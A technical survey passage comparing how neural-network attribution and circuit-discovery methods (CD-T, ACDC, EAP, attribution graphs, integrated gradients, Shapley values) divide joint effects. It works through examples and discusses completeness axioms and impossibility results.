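To find a circuit, CD-T first scores how much each earlier head contributes to the model's output. It keeps the highest-scoring heads, scores what contributes to those, and continues backward. A final step prunes the result. Hsu and colleagues tested this on three tasks for which other researchers had already worked out a circuit by hand:

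- In indirect object identification (IOI), GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to".
- In Greater-than, GPT-2 small has to continue "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.
- In Docstring, a small transformer with four attention layers and no feed-forward layers predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function.

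The CD-T paper compares its method with two others. ACDC tests connections by removing them one at a time and keeps those that matter to the result. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effects of all such changes at once.

CD-T recovered the manual circuits with an average ROC AUC of 97%. A score of 100% would mean that every head in the manual circuit ranked above every head outside it, and 50% is chance. EAP was about as fast as CD-T but did slightly worse on IOI and Greater-than. ACDC did no better than CD-T on any task and often took hours, while CD-T took seconds.

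Hsu and colleagues also measured faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's performance remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. CD-T's circuits were 80% more faithful than random circuits of up to 60% of the model's size. They needed fewer nodes than ACDC's and EAP's circuits to reach a faithfulness of 1. The next table gives results for individual circuits on two of the tasks. The Greater-than score is the probability of later years minus that of earlier ones, and the Docstring score is the correct name's lead over the highest-scoring wrong name.

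| Heads kept | Greater-than: score, correct | Docstring: score, correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.817, 99.2% | 3.661, 100% |
| Manual circuit | 0.768, 98.9% | 2.884, 54% |
| Manual circuit with three extra heads | n/a | 3.524, 66% |
| CD-T circuit | 0.761, 98.1% | 3.235, 57% |

The docstring task also shows a weakness of grading against a manual circuit. CD-T's circuit contained only five of the manual circuit's eight heads, but it included all three extra heads that the original researchers had later found to help. The ROC AUC test used the eight-head circuit as its reference, so it counted those three as mistakes.

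An earlier version of the algorithm had a smaller speed advantage when tested on a BERT model that grades prostate cancer from pathology reports. It took just under two hours to build one level of the circuit, while path patching, a method based on repeated interventions, took more than three and a half. The algorithm's 30 heads recovered 46.0% of the model's performance and path patching's 18 heads recovered 41.9%, while random sets of the same sizes recovered about 1%. Because the two circuits differ in size, the difference in recovered performance is only weak evidence of which method chooses better heads.

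The IOI result is hard to interpret from its score alone. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who mapped the circuit by hand, found that "S-inhibition heads" change the queries of later "name mover heads", which then attend less to the repeated name, "John". The names' keys are not part of an S-inhibition head's output, so if β starts at that head alone, CD-T assigns the products of its contribution to the queries with those keys to the complement.

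CD-T still found three S-inhibition heads. But its equations imply that their scores come from what the name movers copy from the last word's position, not from the change in attention that Wang and colleagues described, so a method can evidently identify the right head while attributing its effect to the wrong mechanism.

### An exact sum and a chosen division

Hsu and colleagues say that CD-T uses equations "with no approximations", in contrast to the gradient estimates of EAP. This is true of the total, because each rule sets γ to the real activation minus β. But the total would be exact for any β, including 0. In the two-token example, 1 + 1 and 0.2 + 1.8 both equal the output exactly.

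The implementation also changes the division because the numbers can become unstable over many layers, especially where β and γ have opposite signs. Where the signs differ, the algorithm sets one of them to 0 and the other to their sum. In example A, 2 and −3 would become either 0 and −1 or −1 and 0, depending on which part it resets. The total is still −1, but the group's positive contribution has either disappeared or become negative. This can happen even where there was no joint term to divide.

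Another adjustment divides each head's score by the average size of the scores in its layer, because typical sizes differ between layers. The adjusted scores, which are used to select heads, no longer add up to the output. This is fine for ranking, but it means that the exact sum of the original scores does little to support the ranking.

Hsu and colleagues don't test CD-T with a different allocation rule, such as one that assigns the mixed products to the values. The high ROC AUC therefore supports the procedure as a whole, including its starting split and adjustments.

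Hsu and colleagues discuss EAP-IG, a slower, more accurate form of EAP that averages gradients along a path, but leave it out of their comparison. This omission matters because a version of EAP-IG has the best average performance on MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). Seth and colleagues also cite evidence that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, so even a wide lead on one faithfulness measure needs checking on another.

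### Freezing the attention weights

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's feed-forward layers with learned features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and graph how the features influence one another on a single prompt. They compute these influences with the attention weights and normalisation denominators fixed at their values on that prompt, which avoids dividing the attention weights.

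With its attention weights fixed, a head computes a weighted sum of values, so the joint term J is 0. Each value gets credit in proportion to the attention it received, which gives the last column of the two-token table. CP-LRP also fixes the attention weights when it passes relevance backward. At a feature, the graph sums the incoming effects before the activation function and then restarts from the feature's actual output, so it doesn't have to divide a joint term there either.

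The joint effect still exists in the network, but the graph shows only what information moved between positions, not why the head moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". It does not show that a head attends to "Sally" because the word before it matches the current word.

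The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question, but not to whatever identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless".

CD-T's query-key rule can credit a group that supplies both sides of a match, so the method doesn't have quite this limitation. Scoring the two occurrences of "Aunt" together could in principle detect their joint effect on attention, which neither would get credit for if scored separately.

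*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines forward splitting with frozen attention. It splits each hidden state into one part per token, or per other component of interest, and keeps the attention weights and the normalisation scale fixed. This solves the problem in the two-token example, but a similar one appears in the feed-forward layers, where the method divides each neuron's output among the parts using a softmax over their contributions to its input. If the group contributes 0 to a neuron and the complement contributes 1, the group still receives 1/(1 + e), or 27%, of the output.

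DePass nevertheless did well. On Llama 2 13B, masking the tokens it ranked highest lowered the probability of the correct answer more than masking those chosen by gradient- or attention-based methods. When Hong and colleagues kept only the top tokens, the methods were about equal. They did not compare DePass with contextual decomposition, so the results don't show whether freezing attention works better than dividing it.

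### Listing the pairs instead of dividing them

Four months after *Circuit Tracing*, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) added an explanation of attention. The paper writes the activations at the reading position and at the attended position as sums of features, plus a bias and an error term. Multiplying the two sums gives one product for each pair of terms, as multiplying out the brackets did in example B. These products add up to the attention score, and the paper lists them by size without assigning the credit for a product to either member of its pair.

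One example from Kamath and colleagues depends almost entirely on such pairs. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. They found heads whose attention scores rise when the query contains "yellow" features and the key contains "banana" features, and other heads that respond to "red" with "banana". CD-T's rule would credit the product of the "yellow" and "banana" features to the group only if the group contained both words.

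They tested the explanation by weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one only in these heads' queries. The heads' attention shifted as predicted, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". In the "Aunt Sally" text, removing features for the names of aunts and uncles from the key at "Sally" made the model predict generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". These interventions are better evidence than a complete sum because they show what the network does when one side of a pair changes.

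However, the list explains attention scores, which the softmax then turns into weights. A position can receive a large weight because its own score is high or because the others are low, and the method doesn't automatically identify the important competing positions. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of features. To track which heads carry each connection, Kamath and colleagues switched to a different kind of learned feature, which made attributions through the feed-forward layers nonlinear again.

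Later work takes several approaches to the same problem. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through the signals that cause a head to attend to a particular pair of tokens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that most attention connections have no effect. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs to account for 90% of the attribution, although the calculation still froze every nonlinearity. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features through an image generator, also keeps the attention weights constant and leaves their causes to future work.

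## The rules compared on the same terms

The table below applies the main rules, as well as occlusion (another name for leave-one-out), build-up and integrated gradients, to the same two examples. Each pair of scores lists the group's score first and the complement's second. λ is the group's share of the joint term J. The last column shows whether the complement keeps its score when the rule is applied again with the complement as the group.

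| Method | Example A (output 0) | λ | Example B (output 0.35) | λ | Scores sum to output | Same scores after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition, LSTM rules | 1, −1 | ½ | 0.30, 0.05 | 0 | yes | A yes, B no |
| Contextual decomposition, ReLU rule | 2, −2 | 0 | n/a | n/a | yes | no |
| Generalised contextual decomposition (IN) | 1, −1 | ½ | 0.70, −0.35 | 1.6 | yes | yes |
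| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.425, −0.075 | ½ | yes | yes |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 1, −1 | ½ | n/a | n/a | yes | yes |
| LRP, source takes all | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.70, −0.35 | 1.6 | yes | yes |
| AttnLRP | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.425, −0.075 | ½ | yes | yes |
| Integrated gradients | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.425, −0.075 | ½ | yes | yes |
| Shapley value | 1, −1 | ½ | 0.425, −0.075 | ½ | yes | yes |
| Occlusion | 0, −2 | 1 for each side | 0.55, 0.05 | 1 for each side | no | yes |
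| Build-up (each side run alone) | 2, 0 | 0 for each side | 0.30, −0.20 | 0 for each side | no | yes |

DeepLIFT's original rules don't cover products, so the Rescale row uses Captum's rule for example B.

The nine complete methods give the group a score of 0, 1 or 2 in example A, and 0.30, 0.425 or 0.70 in example B. Generalised contextual decomposition and LRP with source-takes-all agree on one example but not the other.

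The rules disagree because they divide the joint term differently. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* (2019) proves that for a linear model, which has no joint terms to divide, occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all give the exact Shapley values when the baseline is zero.

Occlusion scores a group by how much the output falls when the group is removed. In example A, removing the group leaves ReLU(−3) = 0, so the output doesn't change and the group scores 0. Removing the complement raises the output from 0 to 2, so the complement scores −2. The two scores add up to −2 although the output is 0. Occlusion counts J in both scores, so the total is off by J.

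Build-up never counts J, so its total is off by the same amount in the other direction. Averaging the two methods' scores gives the two-player Shapley values, which are 1 and −1 in example A.

### Writing the output as a sum of effects

Deng and colleagues compare fourteen methods by expanding the network's output as a Taylor series around the baseline. The series is a polynomial in the differences xᵢ − bᵢ between each feature and its baseline value. A term that contains one feature is part of that feature's separate effect, and a term that contains several is part of their joint effect. An attribution method amounts to a set of weights that set how much of each term goes to each feature.

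Take f = x² + xy + x²y, with a baseline of 0 and both features equal to 1. The term x² is the separate effect of x and is worth 1. The other two terms are joint and are worth 2 together. The four-way difference from the first section gives the same result:

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) = 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2.

This agreement holds in general because setting a feature to its baseline makes xᵢ − bᵢ zero, which removes every term that contains the feature. If only the features in a set T are present, the output is the baseline output plus the separate and joint effects of the features in T.

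Harsanyi dividends, which the game theorist John Harsanyi described in 1963, have the same property. For a set of features S, the dividend is

H(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · f(x_T),

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, and x_T is the input with all features outside T at their baselines. For three features, it is the output with all three, minus the outputs with each pair, plus the outputs with each one alone, minus the baseline output. Only one set of numbers can add up correctly for every T, so Deng and colleagues conclude that the joint terms for S must sum to H(S).

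Lundstrom and Razaviyayn get the same decomposition without a Taylor series. They treat each dividend as a function of the input and call it a synergy function. In the example, the synergy function of x and y is xy + x²y.

The Taylor series also shows which terms make up a dividend, and some methods use that information. The Shapley value uses only the dividend's total of 2 and gives each feature 1. Integrated gradients splits xy and x²y between the features in different proportions.

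### Equal shares or shares by power

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages each feature's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt.

Suppose f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), and x moves from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages ½. Integrated gradients multiplies this average by the distance of 2 to give a score of 1, which is the whole rise in the output. Using only the gradient at the input would give 0. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrated gradients scores add up to the change in output. Computing them takes about 20 to 300 gradient calls.

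For x²y with a baseline of 0, the calculation is:

1. At a fraction t of the way along the line, the gradient for x is 2(tx)(ty) = 2t²xy. The average of 2t² is ⅔, so x gets ⅔ of x²y.
2. The gradient for y is t²x². The average of t² is ⅓, so y gets ⅓.

If x = 2 and y = 3, the output is 12. Integrated gradients gives 8 to x and 4 to y. The Shapley value gives 6 to each, because neither feature produces anything alone. Occlusion gives 12 to each.

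In general, integrated gradients divides each term in proportion to the features' powers. For x²y, this is like splitting the term equally among three factors, x, x and y, so x gets two thirds.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, use the more extreme example x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. The Shapley value still gives each feature half, while integrated gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split "naive", and it does ignore how much faster the output grows with x₁. But equal shares reflect the fact that setting either feature to 0 removes the whole output.

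For min(x₁, x₂), integrated gradients credits only the smaller input, while the Shapley value credits both equally. Sundararajan and colleagues are less insistent about which is right, even though they developed integrated gradients, and say that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective".

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider linear methods whose scores for a function are the limit of their scores for the function's Taylor approximations. They prove that how such a method divides products such as x²y determines all its scores for analytic functions.

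### Where integrated gradients and Rescale coincide

Integrated gradients and Rescale agree on a single neuron σ(s + β + γ) because its output depends only on the sum of the parts. At every point on the line, the gradient is therefore the same for β as for γ, and its average is

[σ(s + β + γ) − σ(s)] / (β + γ).

Multiplying this by β or γ gives the Rescale formula. Deng and colleagues use this argument to show that the two methods have the same weights.

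The function (x₁ + x₂)³ from the Shapley section shows how those weights work. At (5, 1), the output of 216 breaks up into four terms:

| Term | Value | Integrated gradients and Rescale: share of x₁ | Shapley value: share of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁³ | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 3x₁²x₂ | 75 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 3x₁x₂² | 15 | 5 | 7.5 |
| x₂³ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 216 | 180 | 170 |

Rescale gives x₁ the same 180 directly, as five sixths of 216. Under integrated gradients, a feature's share of any single term depends on the powers in that term, not on the features' values. But a large x₁ makes the terms with high powers of x₁ larger, so x₁ gets 55 of the 90 that comes from the joint terms. This is probably why Deng and colleagues warn that integrated gradients may favour bright pixels, and suggest that the Shapley value may be more suitable for classifying images.

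Rescale may not match integrated gradients in larger networks. Sarpong and Commey describe Rescale as converging to integrated gradients for small changes in the input, where the joint terms are also small. For larger changes, a backward method's scores can depend on how the network computes its function. Suppose a method halves every product, as Captum's DeepLIFT does. If the network computes x²y as (x·x)·y, then x gets ½. If it computes x·(x·y), then x gets ½ from the outer product and ¼ from the inner one, for a total of ¾. Integrated gradients gives x ⅔ in both cases because it uses only the gradients of the whole function. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and show that DeepLIFT and LRP lack it.

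This limits what we can learn from the weights about backward methods. Deng and colleagues derive weights one layer at a time for DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP and all the LRP rules they cover except LRP-ε (the proportional rule with its small constant). They also define Deep SHAP as computing exact Shapley values within each layer. In example A, that would give 1 and −1, whereas Deep SHAP's Rescale multiplier gives 0 and 0.

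### Three principles that do not select a rule

Deng and colleagues propose three principles for judging whether a method's weights are fair. Eight of the fourteen methods fail at least one.

| Principle | Methods that fail |
|---|---|
| The expansion behind the scores should leave only a small error | Gradient times input, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM |
| No effect should go to a feature that is not involved in it | LRP-αβ, deep Taylor decomposition, occlusion of patches |
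| The shares of each effect should add up to the whole effect | Occlusion of single features, occlusion of patches, prediction difference |

LRP-αβ divides the score separately among positive and negative contributions, with α and β in place of the earlier p and q. Grad-CAM scores image regions using a convolutional layer's activations and average gradients. Prediction difference is occlusion averaged over several replacement values.

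The positive-only LRP rule violates the second principle when the input to a tanh is the sum of two parts, 3 and −2. The rule gives the whole output, tanh(3 − 2) = 0.762, to the 3. That score includes the separate effect of the −2, which is tanh(−2) = −0.964.

The six methods that pass all three principles are the Shapley value, integrated gradients, expected gradients (integrated gradients averaged over several baselines), Deep SHAP, and the two DeepLIFT rules, Rescale and RevealCancel. These methods still disagree in example A, where Rescale and integrated gradients give attributions of 0 and 0, while RevealCancel and the Shapley value give 1 and −1. They can differ because the principles allow any value of λ when dividing the joint term of −2.

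Some failures also depend on how one applies the principles. In a ReLU network with no biases and a zero baseline, the gradient stays constant along the line from the baseline to the input. Gradient times input, LRP-ε, Rescale and integrated gradients then all give the same scores, yet the first two fail the first principle and the other two pass. Patch occlusion fails the second principle because it gives every pixel the score of its whole patch. If the patch is the group, this objection no longer applies and only the double counting remains.

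Contextual decomposition is not among the fourteen methods. At an LSTM's input gate, each call to it satisfies the third principle, but two group scores from separate calls, taken together, do not, because neither includes the joint term.

Deng and colleagues compared the principles with two existing tests. The first, infidelity, measures how badly a method's scores predict the change in output when the input changes. The second measured how many of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Methods that satisfied all three principles usually had lower infidelity and were slightly better on average at locating objects. These comparisons grouped methods by how many principles they satisfied, so they offer little help in choosing among the six that satisfied all three. Deng and colleagues also say that satisfying the principles doesn't make a method ideal.

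### How far the tests support the formulas

To check their formulas, Deng and colleagues used the Taylor terms to predict each method's scores for models trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. They measured the size of the prediction error as a percentage of the size of the actual scores.

| Method | Polynomial model | Three-layer sigmoid network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
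| Occlusion, single pixels | 0 | 2.46% |
| Occlusion, 2 × 2 patches | 0 | 2.36% |
| Prediction difference | 0 | 2.69% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.12% | 0.82% |
| Expected gradients | 0.16% | 0.90% |
| Shapley value | 0 | 1.18% |

The errors are small, but the test was easy. It used only first- and second-order terms. The polynomial model had no others, so the predictions had to match apart from small errors in computing the integrals. For the sigmoid network, the baseline was the input plus random noise. A short Taylor series is most accurate close to its baseline, so the predictions would match less well with a more distant baseline, such as a black image.

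The test also can't distinguish integrated gradients from the Shapley value. A second-order joint term has the form xᵢxⱼ, with each feature appearing once, and both methods divide it in half, so their predicted scores are identical for the same baseline. The two methods first differ on third-order terms such as x²y, which the test left out.

The experiment covered seven of the fourteen methods and none of the backward ones. The network used sigmoids because a Taylor series needs derivatives of every order, and ReLU has no derivative at zero. For ReLU networks, Deng and colleagues suggest reasoning from softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU.

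For integrated gradients, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn provide some support for this. They prove that as the softplus curve approaches ReLU, the scores approach those of the ReLU network, as long as almost all of the line from baseline to input avoids the corners. This condition fails for max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), where the whole line runs along a corner and integrated gradients is undefined.

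Even a smooth activation function may have a Taylor series that doesn't converge at the input we need. The series for tanh around 0 converges only for inputs smaller than about 1.57 in size. In the earlier tanh example, the two parts are each 1, so their total is 2, and the terms of the series (2, −2.67, 4.27, −6.91, ...) grow without limit. The four-way difference still gives a joint term of −0.559, but we can't get it by adding up these Taylor terms.

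Deng and colleagues take the derivatives at the baseline for most methods, but at the input for gradient times input and LRP-ε. For the function x²y at (2, 3), gradient times input gives 24 to x and 12 to y, three times the output in total. With derivatives at the zero baseline, both scores would be 0. The weights for gradient times input and LRP-ε therefore apply to a different expansion from the one used for the Shapley value or integrated gradients. Taking derivatives at the input also makes the predicted score for gradient times input the same as the method's own formula, so its errors in the table are zero.

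## What completeness settles and what it leaves open

In example A, a ReLU receives 2 from the group and −3 from the complement and outputs 0. Any scores k and −k are complete, including 1 and −1 or −1,000 and 1,000, so completeness doesn't limit the size or sign of either score.

Checking that the scores add up is still useful, because a mismatch in a method that should be complete points to a bug. But a match isn't evidence that the individual scores are right.

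### What completeness does secure

Completeness constrains the scores further when combined with other axioms. Sensitivity requires a score of 0 for any feature that never affects the output. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that completeness and sensitivity together determine every score when a model uses only one feature. That feature gets the whole change in output from the baseline, and the others get 0. Linearity requires each feature's score for a sum of models to equal the sum of its scores for the individual models. Adding linearity extends the result to any model that is a sum of single-feature functions. For 3x₁ + x₂² with a baseline of 0, the first feature must get 3x₁ and the second x₂².

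Example A is not such a sum. The three axioms determine the separate effects, 2 for the group and 0 for the complement, but not how the joint term of −2 is divided. A rule that gives the first of two features 500 times every joint term and the second −499 times would satisfy all three axioms. The scores in example A would then be −998 and 998. A further axiom could limit each share to between 0 and 1, but that would exclude the source-takes-all rule at gates, because that rule's λ is 1.6 in example B.

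Completeness needs a baseline, since without one even a constant model leads to a contradiction. The choice of baseline can also remove the ambiguity. If the complement's baseline in example A is −3 instead of 0, only the group changes between the baseline and the input. The output stays at 0 and there is no joint term, so the obvious split gives 0 to both the group and the complement. This baseline determines k, but it measures only the group's effect when the complement is already present.

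Taimeskhanov and Garreau also prove that any method satisfying the three axioms gives scores close to gradient times input if the model is nearly linear. Their bound on the difference grows with the number of features, the model's curvature, and how strongly the method reacts to small changes in the model. They suggest extending the result to ReLU networks by smoothing the corners, but as the smoothed function approaches a ReLU, its curvature at the corner grows without limit, and so does the bound. In example A the gradient is 0, so half shares of 1 and −1 differ from gradient times input by their full amount.

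They consider the axioms too restrictive. The axioms barely constrain how joint terms are divided, allowing scores such as −998 and 998, but they tightly constrain the scores for separate effects, so further requirements easily contradict them. For example, a local version of sensitivity conflicts with completeness. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ is at least 0 and outputs 0 otherwise, with a baseline of −1 and an input of 5. Small changes around 5 don't affect the output, so local sensitivity requires x₁ to score 0, but completeness requires it to score 1.

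Another is strong symmetry, which requires equal scores for two features whenever swapping them never changes the model's output. This would settle example A at 0 and 0, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂) treats its inputs alike. But for x₁ + x₂ at (3, 1) it would give 2 and 2, while the other axioms require 3 and 1. A weaker form avoids the contradiction by applying only when the two features have equal values, so it doesn't apply to 2 and −3. (Shapley's symmetry axiom compares what players add to the payoff instead, which is how it fixes the shares of J.)

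Taimeskhanov and Garreau therefore keep linearity, add a continuity condition, and drop the other two axioms. A feature's score becomes a weighted average of the model's output over possible inputs, and the user chooses the weights. Suppose we hold the group at 2 and let the complement be −3, −1 or 1 with equal probability. The outputs are 0, 1 and 3, so the group scores 4/3. This avoids the contradictions, but the choice of weights replaces the choice of λ.

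### Why a complete score can mislead

Even when there is no joint term to divide, users may not be able to learn what they want from a complete attribution score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider users who want to know how a model behaves near a particular input. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a higher credit score would help, and a doctor might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

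Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Here linearity only has to hold for sums of single-feature functions. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The baseline, which may be one input or a distribution of inputs, lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include any behaviour of interest near the input, combined with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

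The argument then goes as follows:

1. Choose any behaviour near the input, such as an output that rises with the feature.
2. Let the model depend on that feature alone. Completeness and linearity force the feature's score to equal the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline.
3. Change the model far from the input until the baseline average produces whatever score you like.
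4. Do the same for the opposite behaviour, aiming for the same score.

Two models can have the same score but behave in opposite ways. The table shows an example with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Each model follows one straight line from 0 to 0.5 and another above 0.5.

| Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Effect of a small increase at 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
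| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | output rises | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no change | 1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | output falls | 1 |

A positive score therefore doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature will raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that the feature has no influence. For example, the score in the first model would be 0 if we changed only the model's output at the baseline to 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on tests that use only the score to decide between two possible behaviours. Across all the models in the class, such a test's guaranteed rates of correct decisions for the two behaviours can't add up to more than 1, which random guessing achieves. The gradient does better if the neighbourhood is small enough, because it depends only on the model near the input.

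All three models in the table use a single feature, so J is 0 and the choice of λ has no effect. DeepLIFT would also give a score of 1 in each case, because the only feature has to account for the whole change.

This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable for trained networks than for the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues first address this with models of the form a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline values average 0 and their nth powers average between ½ and 1, the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and half of these models. Their proposition omits the condition that the baseline values average 0, but it needs that condition or a similar one, because with n = 2 and a baseline fixed at 0.866, the sign is wrong for only about 1% of models.

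The experiments are more persuasive. They used ten networks trained on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. The true answers came from moving one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and rerunning the network. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular tasks. Every method was near chance on images, but those tests treated single pixels as features, so they provide little evidence about scores for larger groups.

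They propose defining the task precisely and then querying the model. For example, to find out whether a watermark matters, one can try many values for its pixels and check whether the output changes. They estimate that for ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of models whose output can change by over 1% when the pixels change by up to 5%, with no false alarms. The estimate assumes that the output never changes faster than the input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so they present this approach as a starting point for more efficient methods.

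### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem rules out a guarantee about what users can infer from attribution scores. Sarpong and Commey interpret it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity. Taimeskhanov and Garreau summarize the result more accurately, saying that under such general assumptions, a large positive score doesn't establish that a feature is important for the prediction. Someone who knows more about the model, for instance that it is linear, can still draw conclusions.

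Bilodeau and colleagues discuss an impossibility result about a different failure. Hidde Fokkema and colleagues proved that methods with continuous scores can mislead users about how to change an input near a model's decision boundary, where the right direction of change switches. The newer theorem, by Bilodeau and colleagues, applies at any input.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) deals with strongly correlated features and many possible models. If two features play interchangeable roles in the data, any model that ranks one higher has a counterpart with the same loss that ranks the other higher. In a simulation with equal true effects, the ranking flipped about half the time. These flips are a problem for claims about the data, and they would remain even if everyone agreed on how to divide J in each model.

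### Three ways to read a score

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. But a score can be right or wrong if it is used to answer a definite question about the model.

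In Example A, the group's counterfactual effect depends on which comparison we make. Adding the group alone to the baseline raises the output by 2, removing it from the full input doesn't change the output, and averaging its effect over the two orders of adding the group and its complement gives 1. All three answers are correct, and none has to be complete to be useful. If we score the complement the same way, only the average gives a complete pair of scores.

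This reading also limits k to values between 0 and 2, because a group that comes last with probability p has an average effect of 2(1 − p). A score of 1,000 therefore can't be an average effect of this kind.

Some methods measure different things on different inputs. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives 0 and 0 in example A, which matches adding the complement first. If the parts are 3 and −2, it gives 3 and −2, which matches adding the group first. The group's score therefore equals the effect of removing the group in the first case but not in the second, where removing it would lower the output by 1, not 3.

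A counterfactual score shows what this model does under the stated change, with this input and baseline. It doesn't show what a smaller change would do, or what would happen in the world if someone changed the thing the feature measures. Sarpong and Commey point out that inferring the real-world effect requires assumptions about how the data arose.

The same scores can also be read as a convention for sharing credit. Completeness comes from cost sharing, where, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain, the agents' shares have to cover the total cost. The requirement makes sense there because someone has to pay the bill. In example A, the two sides could be said to have jointly lost 2 and to split the loss, which gives 1 and −1. The whole loss could also be assigned to the complement, which gives 2 and −2. Both accounts describe the network's behavior identically.

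In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) object that equal shares ignore which feature makes an interaction possible. Like Sundararajan and Najmi, they divide each feature's change into small steps, but they use the steps only to divide the joint term. One step per feature gives equal shares, and the result approaches integrated gradients as the steps get smaller. On German credit data, their method changed the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases. On heart disease data, it reversed the sign of a cholesterol score.

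These results show that the convention can matter in practice. Belahcen and Mussard call the equal-share sign an error, but this is true only if their way of dividing the joint term is right. *It Pays to Brag?* (2026) lists several other alternatives to equal shares, including rules that require some contributors to come before others.

Under this reading, the user can say how much credit a named rule gives the group and compare that score with others from the same rule. A share of 1 doesn't mean that removing the group would lower the output by 1.

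If the scores are treated as a tool, the test is whether they help with a task. Someone looking for neurons where evidence cancels would prefer 2 and −2 in example A, because scores of 0 and 0 hide the cancellation. Someone tracing what reached the next layer might prefer 0 and 0. Rieger and colleagues used contextual decomposition scores to improve a skin-cancer classifier, which is a success by this test whether or not the scores divide the joint term correctly.

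Completeness may not matter here. If the task only needs a ranking, multiplying every score by ten does not change the result. The user can conclude that the method will probably help on similar tasks, provided it also beats simpler alternatives such as querying the model directly.

### Reporting the joint term instead of dividing it

For one group and its complement, reporting three numbers avoids the choice of λ: one for the group, one for the complement and one for the joint term. These are 2, 0 and −2 in Example A, and 0.30, −0.20 and 0.25 in Example B. Anyone who prefers a particular λ can still calculate the divided scores from them.

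The three numbers also distinguish cases that can have the same divided scores. Rescale gives 0 and 0 in example A, and it would give the same scores if neither side had sent the neuron anything. The joint term is −2 in example A and would be 0 in the other case.

The number of terms becomes a problem with more features, because there is one for every non-empty set of features. An input with d features has 2ᵈ − 1 terms, which is over a trillion for a 40-word review. Keeping only single words and pairs leaves 820 terms, but the values of the larger joint terms must then be assigned to those 820.

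*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) defines an index for which the user chooses a maximum order k. Each set of k or fewer features keeps its own effect, and each joint term involving more than k features is divided equally among the sets of size k within it. With k = 1, this is the ordinary Shapley value.

The earlier ReLU with inputs of +4, −2 and −3 shows what happens at k = 2:

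| Set | Own effect | Score at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| +4 alone | 4 | 4 |
| −2 alone, −3 alone | 0 each | 0 each |
| +4 with −2 | −2 | −5/3 |
| +4 with −3 | −3 | −8/3 |
| −2 with −3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| All three | 1 | divided among the pairs |

The scores add up to the output of 0, but −2 and −3 now appear to interact by themselves, although the ReLU outputs 0 whenever +4 is absent. Choosing k = 3 would remove this artefact. At k = 2, the allocation problem has only moved from single features to pairs.

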